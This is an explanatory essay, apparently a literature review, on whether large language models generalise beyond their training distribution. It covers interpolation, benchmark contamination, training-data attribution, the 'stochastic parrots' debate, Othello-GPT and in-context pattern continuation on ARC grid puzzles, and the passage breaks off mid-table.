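# Can large language models generalise beyond their training distribution? Evidence from in-context pattern continuation and self-correction

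## The training distribution and what counts as going beyond it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers fit billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to an enormous collection of writing and code, and the resulting program can answer questions, write software and work through mathematics problems. Researchers disagree about what such a model can do with a problem unlike anything in that collection. Some think it can only rework its training text, a view best known by the slogan "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Others think that training on enough text gives a model rules and procedures that carry over to new cases. Much of the disagreement is about the word "beyond", because people who say that a model has or hasn't gone beyond its training data often mean different things, some of which a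 trivial program could do.

### From text to predictions

A model works on tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes token sequences as "integer encodings of text strings". A program splits the text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new unit, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several.

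Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole sequence:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of starting with "the", times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat". During training, the software runs the model over real text and adjusts the weights slightly so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. To generate text, the software picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model gives every string some probability, so its output isn't confined to sequences from the training text. Generalisation therefore depends on whether the model gives high probability to the right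 strings.

Developers train language models in stages. The largest by far is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in general text. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts about 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, 34 billion in a second stage and only 1.6 billion for everything after that. The last part includes training the model to imitate example answers, as well as reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts, a checker or rating system scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning makes it harder to define the training set, because the model learns partly from text it wrote itself, which no web archive contains.

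A model's weights stay fixed after training, but it can still learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. If a user types three invented words, each followed by its reversal, and then a fourth word, a capable model will reverse the fourth. This complicates any claim that a task is new to a model, because the prompt can demonstrate a task that the training data did not contain.

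The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different texts and tasks occur in the training data. Classical machine learning tests a model on new examples from the same distribution. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ from the training data in some stated way, such as their symbols, their length or the rule behind them. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) points out that "out-of-distribution" is less clearly defined for language than elsewhere in machine learning, partly because nobody has a good probabilistic description of natural language to compare new text against.

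### What outsiders know about the data

A more basic obstacle is that nobody outside the company can inspect the training data of most commercial models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on, which would help show whether those tests go beyond the training distribution.

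Companies have reasons to stay vague about their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, notes that copyright suits reward opacity, and that xAI has fought California's disclosure law in court, arguing that it threatens the company's trade secrets. California and the European Union now require companies to publish summaries of their training data, but only general ones. OpenAI's Californian disclosure, as Orr describes it, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) aims at a "common minimal baseline". AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment of the European summaries by an Irish research group, lists 80 summaries that the group could find and 46 models that seem to need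 one but have none. It gives OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Even a far better summary would not show whether a particular puzzle was in the training data.

The cleanest evidence comes from a handful of models whose makers publish everything, including their training data, such as the OLMo and Pythia families. These models are smaller and weaker than the best commercial ones, so researchers who can check the training data are usually not testing the most capable systems.

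### New strings are ordinary

"Beyond the training distribution" commonly refers to four situations. The output may be a string that never occurred in training. The input may lie outside the convex hull of the training points, a term explained below. The task may require applying a known rule to new symbols or longer sequences. Or it may require a rule, or a combination of rules, that was absent from training.

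Language models commonly produce strings that never occurred in their training data, simply because there are so many possible strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible strings of ten tokens. Only one such string starts at each position in a corpus, so even 4.6 trillion tokens contain fewer than one in 10³⁴ of the possible strings.

Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, which makes the comparison unfair. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, offer a fairer one for the Pile, a public training corpus of 334 billion tokens. They assume that nine tokens in ten carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty given the preceding text, equivalent to a choice among about 3.5 equally likely continuations. A 50-token passage would then have about 2⁸¹, or 2.4 × 10²⁴, comparably likely versions,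 which is about seven trillion for every position in the Pile. They estimate that almost every string of 23 or more tokens should be new. They concede that the assumption may be strong, but it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

When Merrill and colleagues let Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile, write freely, 93% of the ten-token strings it produced did not appear in the Pile. The figure was 98% for human text written after the Pile was collected, so the model copied more than people do. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) had found, with smaller models, that strings of more than six words were almost always new.

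Models sometimes copy their training data, and how often depends heavily on the prompt. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked 200,000 outputs of three open models against their full training corpora. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, fewer than 1% of outputs contained a run of 50 or more tokens found in the corpus, compared with 9% to 14% when the prompt was the opening of a real training document. With no prompt, OLMo 3 produced such a run 41% of the time, mostly coding exercises and other code. These were all base models, and training after pretraining could raise or lower the rates.

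None of this tells for or against the parrot view. A program that shuffled sentences at random would produce new strings all day.

### Why "interpolation" needs a looser meaning

Sceptics often argue that models merely interpolate between training examples. Interpolation has an exact meaning in geometry, where each example is a point, a list of d numbers. The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to one. For two points the hull is the line segment between them, and for three it is the triangle they form. A model interpolates when a new point lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside.

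Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that interpolation in this sense almost never happens in more than about a hundred dimensions. They start from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N training points and one new point, all drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that the new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points tends to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. The number of training points needed therefore grows exponentially with d. As a rough guide, it is about 10¹³ in 100 dimensions and 6 × 10²⁷ in 200.

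A point lies outside the convex hull of the training data whenever it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction. There are few independent directions in two dimensions, but so many in two hundred that an ordinary new example will almost surely be more extreme in one of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same observation and concludes that, with data of high intrinsic dimension, a model must extrapolate even when test and training examples come from the same distribution.

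Images and sentences vary in far fewer ways than their raw coordinates suggest, but this alone does not make new examples likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues found that how many samples this takes depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, so a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions still needs exponentially many samples. They also took the internal representation of a trained image classifier and kept only some of its 512 coordinates. With 10 coordinates, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for two collections of photographs.

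The experiments used synthetic points and images, not text, so applying the result to language models is an inference, though it looks like a safe one. If each token in a sequence gets its own coordinate, every distinct sequence is like a corner of a cube, and no corner is an average of other corners. Inside the model, vectors with thousands of coordinates represent the text, and the argument would weaken only if those vectors all lay close to a low-dimensional flat subspace.

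Critics who say "mere interpolation" would therefore be wrong about nearly every input to nearly every modern system if they meant it geometrically. Extrapolating in the geometric sense is no achievement either, since an image classifier does it even when it mislabels an image. Distance from the training data still matters, though. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images all fall outside the hull of the training images, but only to a limited extent. From here on, "interpolation" therefore has its looser, more useful meaning of answering a new case by blending or lightly adapting similar training examples. Whether a model interpolates in this sense is harder to test than where a point lies, because it depends on how the model gets its answers.

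### New material and new rules

The real dispute is about the other two situations. A model that has learned to add three-digit numbers may be given thirty-digit numbers, or sums in which invented symbols stand for the digits. In both cases, it has to apply a familiar rule to unfamiliar material. Success would show that the model has something more general than a set of memorised sums, because it would have to carry correctly at lengths or with symbols that those sums don't contain.

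Generalising to a rule that was entirely absent from the training data is more demanding, and it is much harder to verify that the rule was absent. A newly invented board game, for example, will probably have turns, pieces and captures, which are all common in the training data. New combinations of familiar skills are an intermediate case. OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, makes similar distinctions between harder instances of a known problem type, new combinations of skills, and problems that require an unfamiliar strategy. In practice, a rule called "absent" is nearly always absent only as a whole, with some of its parts present, and the dispute is usually about how large those parts are.

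### The tests, and what a pass is worth

Researchers look for generalisation beyond the training data in six main ways. Each rules out some explanations of a correct answer but not others.

| Test | What a pass rules out | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty by construction: researchers control all the training data, or invent the task after training ended | Recall of the test item | Whether a small, tidy case carries over to large models; whether the new task reuses familiar parts |
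| Substituted symbols: same rule, arbitrary signs or words in place of the usual ones | Dependence on the usual words and their associations | That the rule itself was common in training |
| Altered versions of familiar problems: a changed number or condition makes the well-known answer wrong | Recitation of the published answer | A memorised template with slots for the numbers |
| Longer problems: more steps than any training example | Lookup of solved cases of that length | Whether the method holds further out |
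| New combinations of skills | A stored routine for the whole task | That every part, and a way of joining such parts, was familiar |
| Searching the training data, or attributing answers to it | Verbatim copying (search); heavy reliance on a few documents in the sample that contain the answer (attribution) | Reworded sources (search); influential documents outside the sample (attribution) |

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gives a small example of inputs that are out-of-distribution by construction. It is hard to be certain that an input is new to a model trained on much of the web, so the paper uses a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of spelling mistakes, with single characters as tokens. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words in the test text. The model had essentially never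 met a typo, so increasing the share of misspelt words moves the input further from the training distribution.

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as passes. Suppose a model has learned the right procedure for long addition but makes an error on 1% of steps. It will finish a 100-step problem without error only about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and a 500-step problem less than 1% of the time. We would therefore expect accuracy to collapse on longer problems whether the model lacks a general rule or has one but occasionally misapplies it. When a test substitutes new symbols, they may be split into awkward tokens, so the model may fail because it misreads the problem rather than because it reasons badly. Failures on altered versions of famous problems are more informative when the model gives the original answer, because it has very probably recalled it.

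### Contamination, including the reworded kind

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. Developers screen for it, mostly by looking for shared runs of characters or words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this screening misses most semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same task as a test item in different words, or a broader task that includes it. OLMo 3's training data contained at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the paper's test problems from Codeforces, a programming-competition site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The researchers also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the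 model's reinforcement-learning data, an error that the OLMo team has since fixed.

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how the duplicates affect scores. They trained OLMo 3 on reworded copies of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short narratives. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% or higher, and it rose equally on the half left out of the added training. Scores on a related test, built from detective puzzles, did not change. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on new items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. When they used a more realistic four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples, three different models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the held-out problems than copies trained without the duplicates.

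The results don't fully fit the label "shallow". OLMo 3 scored near chance on the detective puzzles to begin with, so a flat result there is weak evidence that nothing transferred. On MBPP, training on reworded duplicates also raised the score on a separate programming test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, which is the kind of transfer that "shallow" is meant to exclude. Still, the experiments undermine a common defence of benchmark scores. Showing that a test item was missing from the training data isn't enough if forty close variants of it were there. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are confounded, but warn against reading them as illusory.

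### Tracing answers back to training documents

If the training data is available, the most direct way to look for the source of an answer is to search that data. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, which takes about four and a half seconds to find the parts of a model's response that appear word for word anywhere in 4.6 trillion tokens. Each lookup is fast because every possible starting point in the corpus has been sorted alphabetically in advance. In one demonstration, the model solved a combinatorics problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found the key line of the calculation verbatim in the model's post-training data.

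That is suggestive, but Liu and colleagues stress that a match doesn't prove causation, because the model might have written the same line without that document. The lack of a match doesn't mean much either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a program makes OLMoTrace lose the true source of longer passages, because each changed name splits the match in two. Where the matches fall in a response also matters. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral dilemmas and found little overlap with the training data overall. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% were in the decision itself.

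Attribution goes after causes. To learn exactly how a document affected an answer, one would delete it, train the model again and compare, which is hopelessly expensive for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result instead. They ask how the weights would move if the document counted slightly more in training, and how that movement would change the log-probability f of the answer:

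influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and H describes the curvature of the training objective around their current values. ∇L is the direction in which the document's prediction error grows fastest, and ∇f is the direction in which the answer's log-probability grows fastest. A large positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as two-step arithmetic or finding the slope of a line through two points. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and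 30% of the larger one's, compared with 7% and zero for the mathematical questions. The influential documents for mathematics tended to show how to do that kind of problem. Code or formulas for computing a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, while for factual questions the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next.

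This is about the best available evidence that models can learn a procedure from text and apply it, rather than retrieve a stored solution. Ruis and colleagues discuss a serious gap in it. Their 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining data, so influential documents that contain the mathematical answers may exist outside the sample. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, and those documents did not rank as influential. They also did not account for later training and examined only some of the model's layers. The generalisation they found is modest, since it consists of applying a familiar procedure to new numbers, and it is not evidence about whether models can follow rules that were absent from the data.

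Newer work tries to establish whether influential training examples actually cause what a model learns. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces components inside a model, rather than its answers, back to training examples, then intervenes on those examples to check whether the components' formation depends on them.

### Whether one success predicts another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's success on one of these tests predicts how it will do on the rest. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They gave models from two open families, OPT and OLMo 2, a little extra training on one collection of sentence pairs, and tested them at intervals on seven others that differ from it in various ways.

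Better models tend to be better at everything, so raw scores on the seven collections would rise together. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve for each outside collection that predicts a model's score from its score on the training collection's own test. They then checked whether the remainders for different collections, meaning how much better or worse the model did than predicted, rose and fell together. They found no consistent pattern. The remainders for two collections could move together in one model and in opposite directions in another, and larger models were no more consistent than small ones. Even before this adjustment, one OPT model with 30 billion weights scored 86% on one outside collection and 49.7%, about chance, on another.

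This seems to clash with *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which found across a wide range of image models that accuracy on familiar data strongly predicts accuracy on shifted data. Both results can hold, because Miller and colleagues describe the overall trend in which scores rise together, while Boglioni and colleagues subtract that trend and examine what is left. That remainder is what would justify saying that a model has found the true rule and not a shortcut, and it doesn't carry over reliably from one test to the next. Boglioni and colleagues studied only a single task and models of at most 32 billion weights, and their checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive. It would therefore be rash to assume the same of the strongest current systems, but the burden of proof still falls on anyone who wants to infer general ability from one impressive result.

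In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 proposes asking how far a model can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen, instead of treating generalisation as something a model has or lacks. Distance does matter, since a model may solve problems twice as long as its training examples and fail at ten times the length. But if success under one kind of change is such weak evidence of success under another, a claim about generalisation has to name the kind of change as well as its size. For example, if a model trained on 20-digit addition can add 40-digit numbers, that gives little reason to expect it to cope with digits written backwards.

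## The stochastic parrot claim and what it predicts

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the source of the "stochastic parrot" slogan, barely discusses whether language models can go beyond their training data. It asks whether the models have become too big, and mostly discusses their cost, carbon emissions, bias and undocumented data. It cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. It also points out that the training text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men. It recommends that developers collect only as much text as they can document.

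Bender and colleagues defined a stochastic parrot in a single sentence, at the end of a subsection on why machine-written text seems coherent to readers. They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". By "language model" they meant a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text before or around them. "Forms" are the words and marks themselves, as opposed to what people mean by them, and "stochastic" means involving chance.

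"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns that people automatically interpret language by guessing what the speaker believes and intends, even when there is no speaker. In one of its examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, so its readers assumed it was what he meant.

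Bender and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking that language models understand nothing. First, when researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding, they found that the models' success had depended on those cues. Second, training text contains only form, so a model trained on it has no access to meaning. Better models could overturn the first reason but not the second, which is theoretical. The paper comes closest to predicting a limit when it states that models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", but it doesn't explain how to tell in advance which tasks those are.

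### The octopus on the cable

Bender had worked out the theoretical argument a year earlier with the computational linguist Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They treat meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent behind it, or what the speaker wants to achieve by using it. Intents are about things outside language. They define understanding as recovering i from e, and argue that a learner who has seen only expressions has no basis for doing this.

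In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. It also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and can be used in place of each other. Then O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

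Small talk goes well, because O has seen plenty of it. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it went. O has never come across a rope or a coconut and can't build anything, but a reply like "Cool idea, great job!" would probably satisfy A, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks she has. Bender and Koller argue that O can't help, because a useful answer depends on connecting words to actual sticks and bears. If A survived the attack, she would realise that she hadn't been talking to B.

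The octopus story combines a claim about what O understands with a prediction about what O will get wrong, and the prediction has held up poorly. *Climbing towards NLU* says a model's internal representations are insufficient for building a coconut catapult correctly. *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, a blog post, replies that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult, and that standard tests cover similar practical problems, such as separating egg yolks with a water bottle. But the web is full of advice on catapults and bears, while O had only two people's messages, so the two cases aren't quite comparable. A fair test would use a device that nobody had described.

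Arithmetic is a clearer case. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", got poor continuations, and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. In the same year, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported 100% accuracy on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition for a model trained only to predict text. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found 17. One could reply that addition needs only form after all. That would save the argument about meaning, but then we couldn't use the argument to predict what models will fail at.

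### A description more than a hypothesis

In 2026 Bender returned to the phrase in a post called "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions". Her *Media* page also lists a June interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, whose headline includes the words "Sets the Record Straight". Her co-author Margaret Mitchell published a post called "No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot". According to a comment under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the different arguments that go by the name, Mitchell distinguishes language models from "AI systems", which she doesn't count as parrots, and defends the phrase as a guard against treating machines as people. This distinction fits the 2021 definition, which covers text predictors but doesn't specify what to call a product that adds search, a calculator and a program checker.

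Much of Bender's other recent work is also about vocabulary. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to chess programs, protein-structure prediction, transcription and text generators. Her February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), lists the "computational metaphor" among the ways AI research and sales dehumanise people.

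The 2021 text gives little support for reading the stochastic parrot claim as an empirical hypothesis. Bender and colleagues wrote that a model's text "can't have been" grounded in intent or in any model of the world, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". They inferred this from how developers build the system, and no test score bears on it. In *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of the passage, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raises the objection that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He answers that the data preserve the surface of those exchanges but lose the intent.

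Bender has sometimes made claims that do sound testable. In a November 2024 lecture, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", according to *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* in the student newspaper The Student Life. She compared using a model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is false, since a random process doesn't add two-digit numbers correctly every time. She may have meant that training rewards likely text whether or not it is true. That describes pretraining reasonably well, but it is a poor description of reinforcement learning when a checker rewards only correct answers.

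### Three claims under one name

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* finds at least three arguments combined in the 2021 paper: that models lack the right kind of internal process, that their training method can't produce understanding, and that language needs a social grounding they don't have. As a result, people with quite different views agree on a slogan, which *Hunting* calls a "conflationary alliance", a term borrowed from the researcher Andrew Critch. Sorting the claims by what could count against them is more useful for weighing evidence.

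The copying claim is that models reproduce or stitch together pieces of their training text. Searches of training corpora have shown that this is mostly wrong for long passages. But "stitching" can also refer to shorter pieces. The claim rules out less as the pieces get shorter, and if single words count, it applies to human writing too.

Bender has argued most carefully for the meaning claim, which is that a model's words don't refer to anything or express any intent. A footnote in the 2021 paper distinguishes steering a model towards particular styles or topics from communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of the output. A model could improve enormously without changing the answer. Some scholars think this is the wrong standard for meaning. *Mapping Latent Spaces*, an essay on what these models offer historians, observes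 that historians routinely find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, which never had a single author with a clear purpose.

Critics often cite mistakes as evidence for the meaning claim. The encyclopaedia article *Stochastic parrot* gives an example in which a wet newspaper falls off a table and "my favorite newspaper" fires its editor. Some models agreed that "the wet newspaper that fell down off the table" could replace "my favorite newspaper", though the first is an object and the second an institution. If such a mistake supports the claim, a later model's correct answer must count against it. But the claim is about intent and accountability, which gives no reason to treat a correct answer as evidence against it.

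The generalisation claim is that models can't handle cases unlike their training data. The 2021 paper never states it in those words, though the predictions about the bear and arithmetic come close. Most people who dismiss a model as "just a parrot" seem to mean this claim, and evidence from pattern continuation and self-correction can test it. That evidence is also relevant to the looser forms of the copying claim, but not to the meaning claim.

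### Hinton's reply and the Othello model

The neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known reply in a 2023 interview with *60 Minutes*. He granted that models only predict the next word, but argued that predicting it really accurately requires understanding the sentence. His example was a puzzle he had given to GPT-4. The rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms white and leaving the yellow ones.

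Hinton first infers from accurate prediction that the model works out the facts behind the text, since no stock of phrases could cover every such puzzle. He then counts working out the facts as understanding. A critic can reject the first step, because a large collection of shortcuts might predict ordinary text well but break down on unusual text. The second step fails under Bender's definition, because a system could work out any number of facts without intending to communicate anything.

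Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested the inference on a board game. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The model, Othello-GPT, received only the names of squares, with no board or rules. Its preferred next move was illegal about one time in 10,000. To rule out memorisation, they left all games with one particular opening move out of another copy's training data, then tested that copy on games with that opening. It chose an illegal move about twice in 10,000 times.

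They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each square on the board from the model's internal activity. The best probes were wrong on about 2% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter when the network had random weights. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity to flip a disc on the encoded board. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, even when no legal game could have produced it. For this small system, at least, learning to predict sequences of moves had produced a representation of the board that controlled the predictions.

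One objection to the Othello-GPT result is that Othello is too easy a world to model. A list of moves completely determines the board position, while the text of the web leaves most facts about the world undetermined. Salvaggio accepts that a language model may be grounded in a model of "its own world", a closed system, but denies that this connects it to ours. Another objection is that internal models can be patchy. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by their directions contained streets that could not exist, and some of the models did much worse when the researchers forced detours. The Othello-GPT result still refutes the view that next-token prediction can never produce a world model, but it leaves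 open how good any particular system's world model is.

It also leaves the claim about meaning unchanged. A pocket calculator can add numbers that nobody has added before, but nobody thinks it means anything by the total. Similarly, an octopus that had worked out the rules of arithmetic from the telegraph could answer every sum A sent, including new ones, without knowing that A was counting coconuts. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, a debate between Bender and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, offered its audience a choice between real understanding and calculation that simulates it. A model that calculates correct answers to new problems would generalise widely but, in Bender's sense, would still mean nothing by those answers.

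### What a pure interpolator would do

We can test whether a model generalises by working out what we would see if it only interpolated between similar training examples. Take the prompt "2 + 3 = 6, 4 + 1 = 6, 5 + 2 = 8, 7 + 6 = ?". The rule is to add the numbers and then add one, so the answer is 14. A model that relies on similar training text should answer 13, and one that copies the nearest example in the prompt should answer 8 or 6. The interpolation claim therefore predicts that accuracy will fall as a pattern becomes rarer in the training data, even if the pattern is no harder, and that errors will shift towards the familiar answer.

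It also makes a prediction about extra examples. Suppose a model in effect starts with odds on each possible rule, according to how common the rule was in training, and that each example in the prompt is L times more probable under the unusual rule than under the usual one. Then:

odds after k examples = starting odds × Lᵏ

If the unusual rule starts at a million to one against and L is 100, three examples bring the odds to even and a fourth makes them 100 to 1 in favour. But if the model gives no weight to rules that were absent from training, the odds start at zero and stay there however many examples the prompt contains. A model that can assemble rules from familiar parts, such as "add" and "add one", gives some weight to combinations that did not appear in training, so examples should improve its performance. Steady improvement with more examples of a rule absent from training would therefore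 count against the strict form of the claim, as long as the test item differs enough from the examples that copying one of them gives the wrong answer.

For self-correction, the prediction depends on which answers the model changes. Training text contains many exchanges in which one person asks "are you sure?" and another apologises and says something different. A model that merely continued such exchanges would change right answers about as often as wrong ones. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of wrong answers that become right, and b the share of right answers that become wrong, then:

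change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × b

Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right at first, then changes a fifth of them regardless of whether they are right, and half of the wrong answers it changes become right. It corrects 10% of its wrong answers (c = 0.1) and spoils 20% of its right ones (b = 0.2), so it gains 3 percentage points, loses 14 and ends at 59%. A model that could detect its mistakes might change half of its wrong answers, again correcting half of those it changes, and only 2% of its right ones. It would end at about 76%.

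Textbooks and forums are full of worked checks on ordinary problems, so selective correction would refute the generalisation claim only if it happened on problems whose solutions and typical mistakes the model had not seen. A failure to self-correct is harder to interpret, since a model may apply a rule correctly in most new cases and still be poor at judging which of its answers are wrong.

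## Continuing unfamiliar patterns from examples in the prompt

If language models only blended similar training examples, they should struggle to continue a pattern made of symbols that never occur together in ordinary text. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tests this with prompts that contain examples but no instructions. In one prompt, 5 3 0 becomes 3 5, 7 6 1 becomes 6 7, and 9 2 3 becomes 2 9. The model then has to supply the output for 4 8 5.

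Swapping the first two digits and dropping the third fits all three examples, so the prompt should continue "8 4". No example has that output, so a model can't get it by copying one of them. The first two examples also fit a rule that drops the smallest digit and puts the other two in ascending order, but in the third example that rule would turn 9 2 3 into 3 9 instead of 2 9.

Nothing in the rule depends on digits. Suppose 5 becomes "symb", 3 becomes "Fail" and so on, using one of the random vocabularies from the study. The prompt is then:

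symb Fail offence, Fail symb; Ul swung Subject, swung Ul; Chromebook Lub Fail, Lub Chromebook; Chev escalate symb,

The same rule gives "escalate Chev". We can safely assume that no training document contains this sequence. The rule depends on the position of each word, not its meaning.

### Grid puzzles in digits and in random words

Mirchandani and colleagues ran a much harder version of this test on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019, now usually called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few example pairs of coloured input and output grids, 3.3 on average, and the solver must produce the output for a new input. In one puzzle, four coloured cells in the middle of a grid move out to its corners. The solver sees the whole puzzle at once, whereas the later ARC-AGI-3 uses games that the solver has to explore. The researchers wrote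 each grid as rows of digits, with one digit per colour, and had the model continue the text.

Text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from 2022, solved 85 of 800 puzzles. An earlier version, text-davinci-001, solved 11. When the researchers replaced the ten digits with random tokens from the model's vocabulary, text-davinci-003 solved 44 puzzles on average, give or take 6 depending on the tokens. A brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations had solved 130. These scores are now out of date, but they were surprising at the time because nobody had trained the model on grids or told it what the puzzles were.

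Language models had earlier scored near zero on the same puzzles, and Mirchandani and colleagues traced this to formatting. If a row reads "8686", the tokenizer may split it into "86" and "86", which hides the alternating digits from the model. Adding a space before each digit solved the problem. The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence about whether models could infer the rules.

### Longer strings, more rules and sine waves

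Chollet's puzzles were public, so a model might have seen some of them in training. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore also wrote a program that generates new puzzles by combining simple operations on strings, such as reversing, swapping and repeating. On these, text-davinci-003 scored 75% with digits and 58% with random tokens. Accuracy fell as either the length of the strings or the number of operations increased.

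| Length | Number of rules | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 100% | 93% |
| 8 | 0 (copying) | 100% | 88% |
| 8 | 7 | 92% | 49% |
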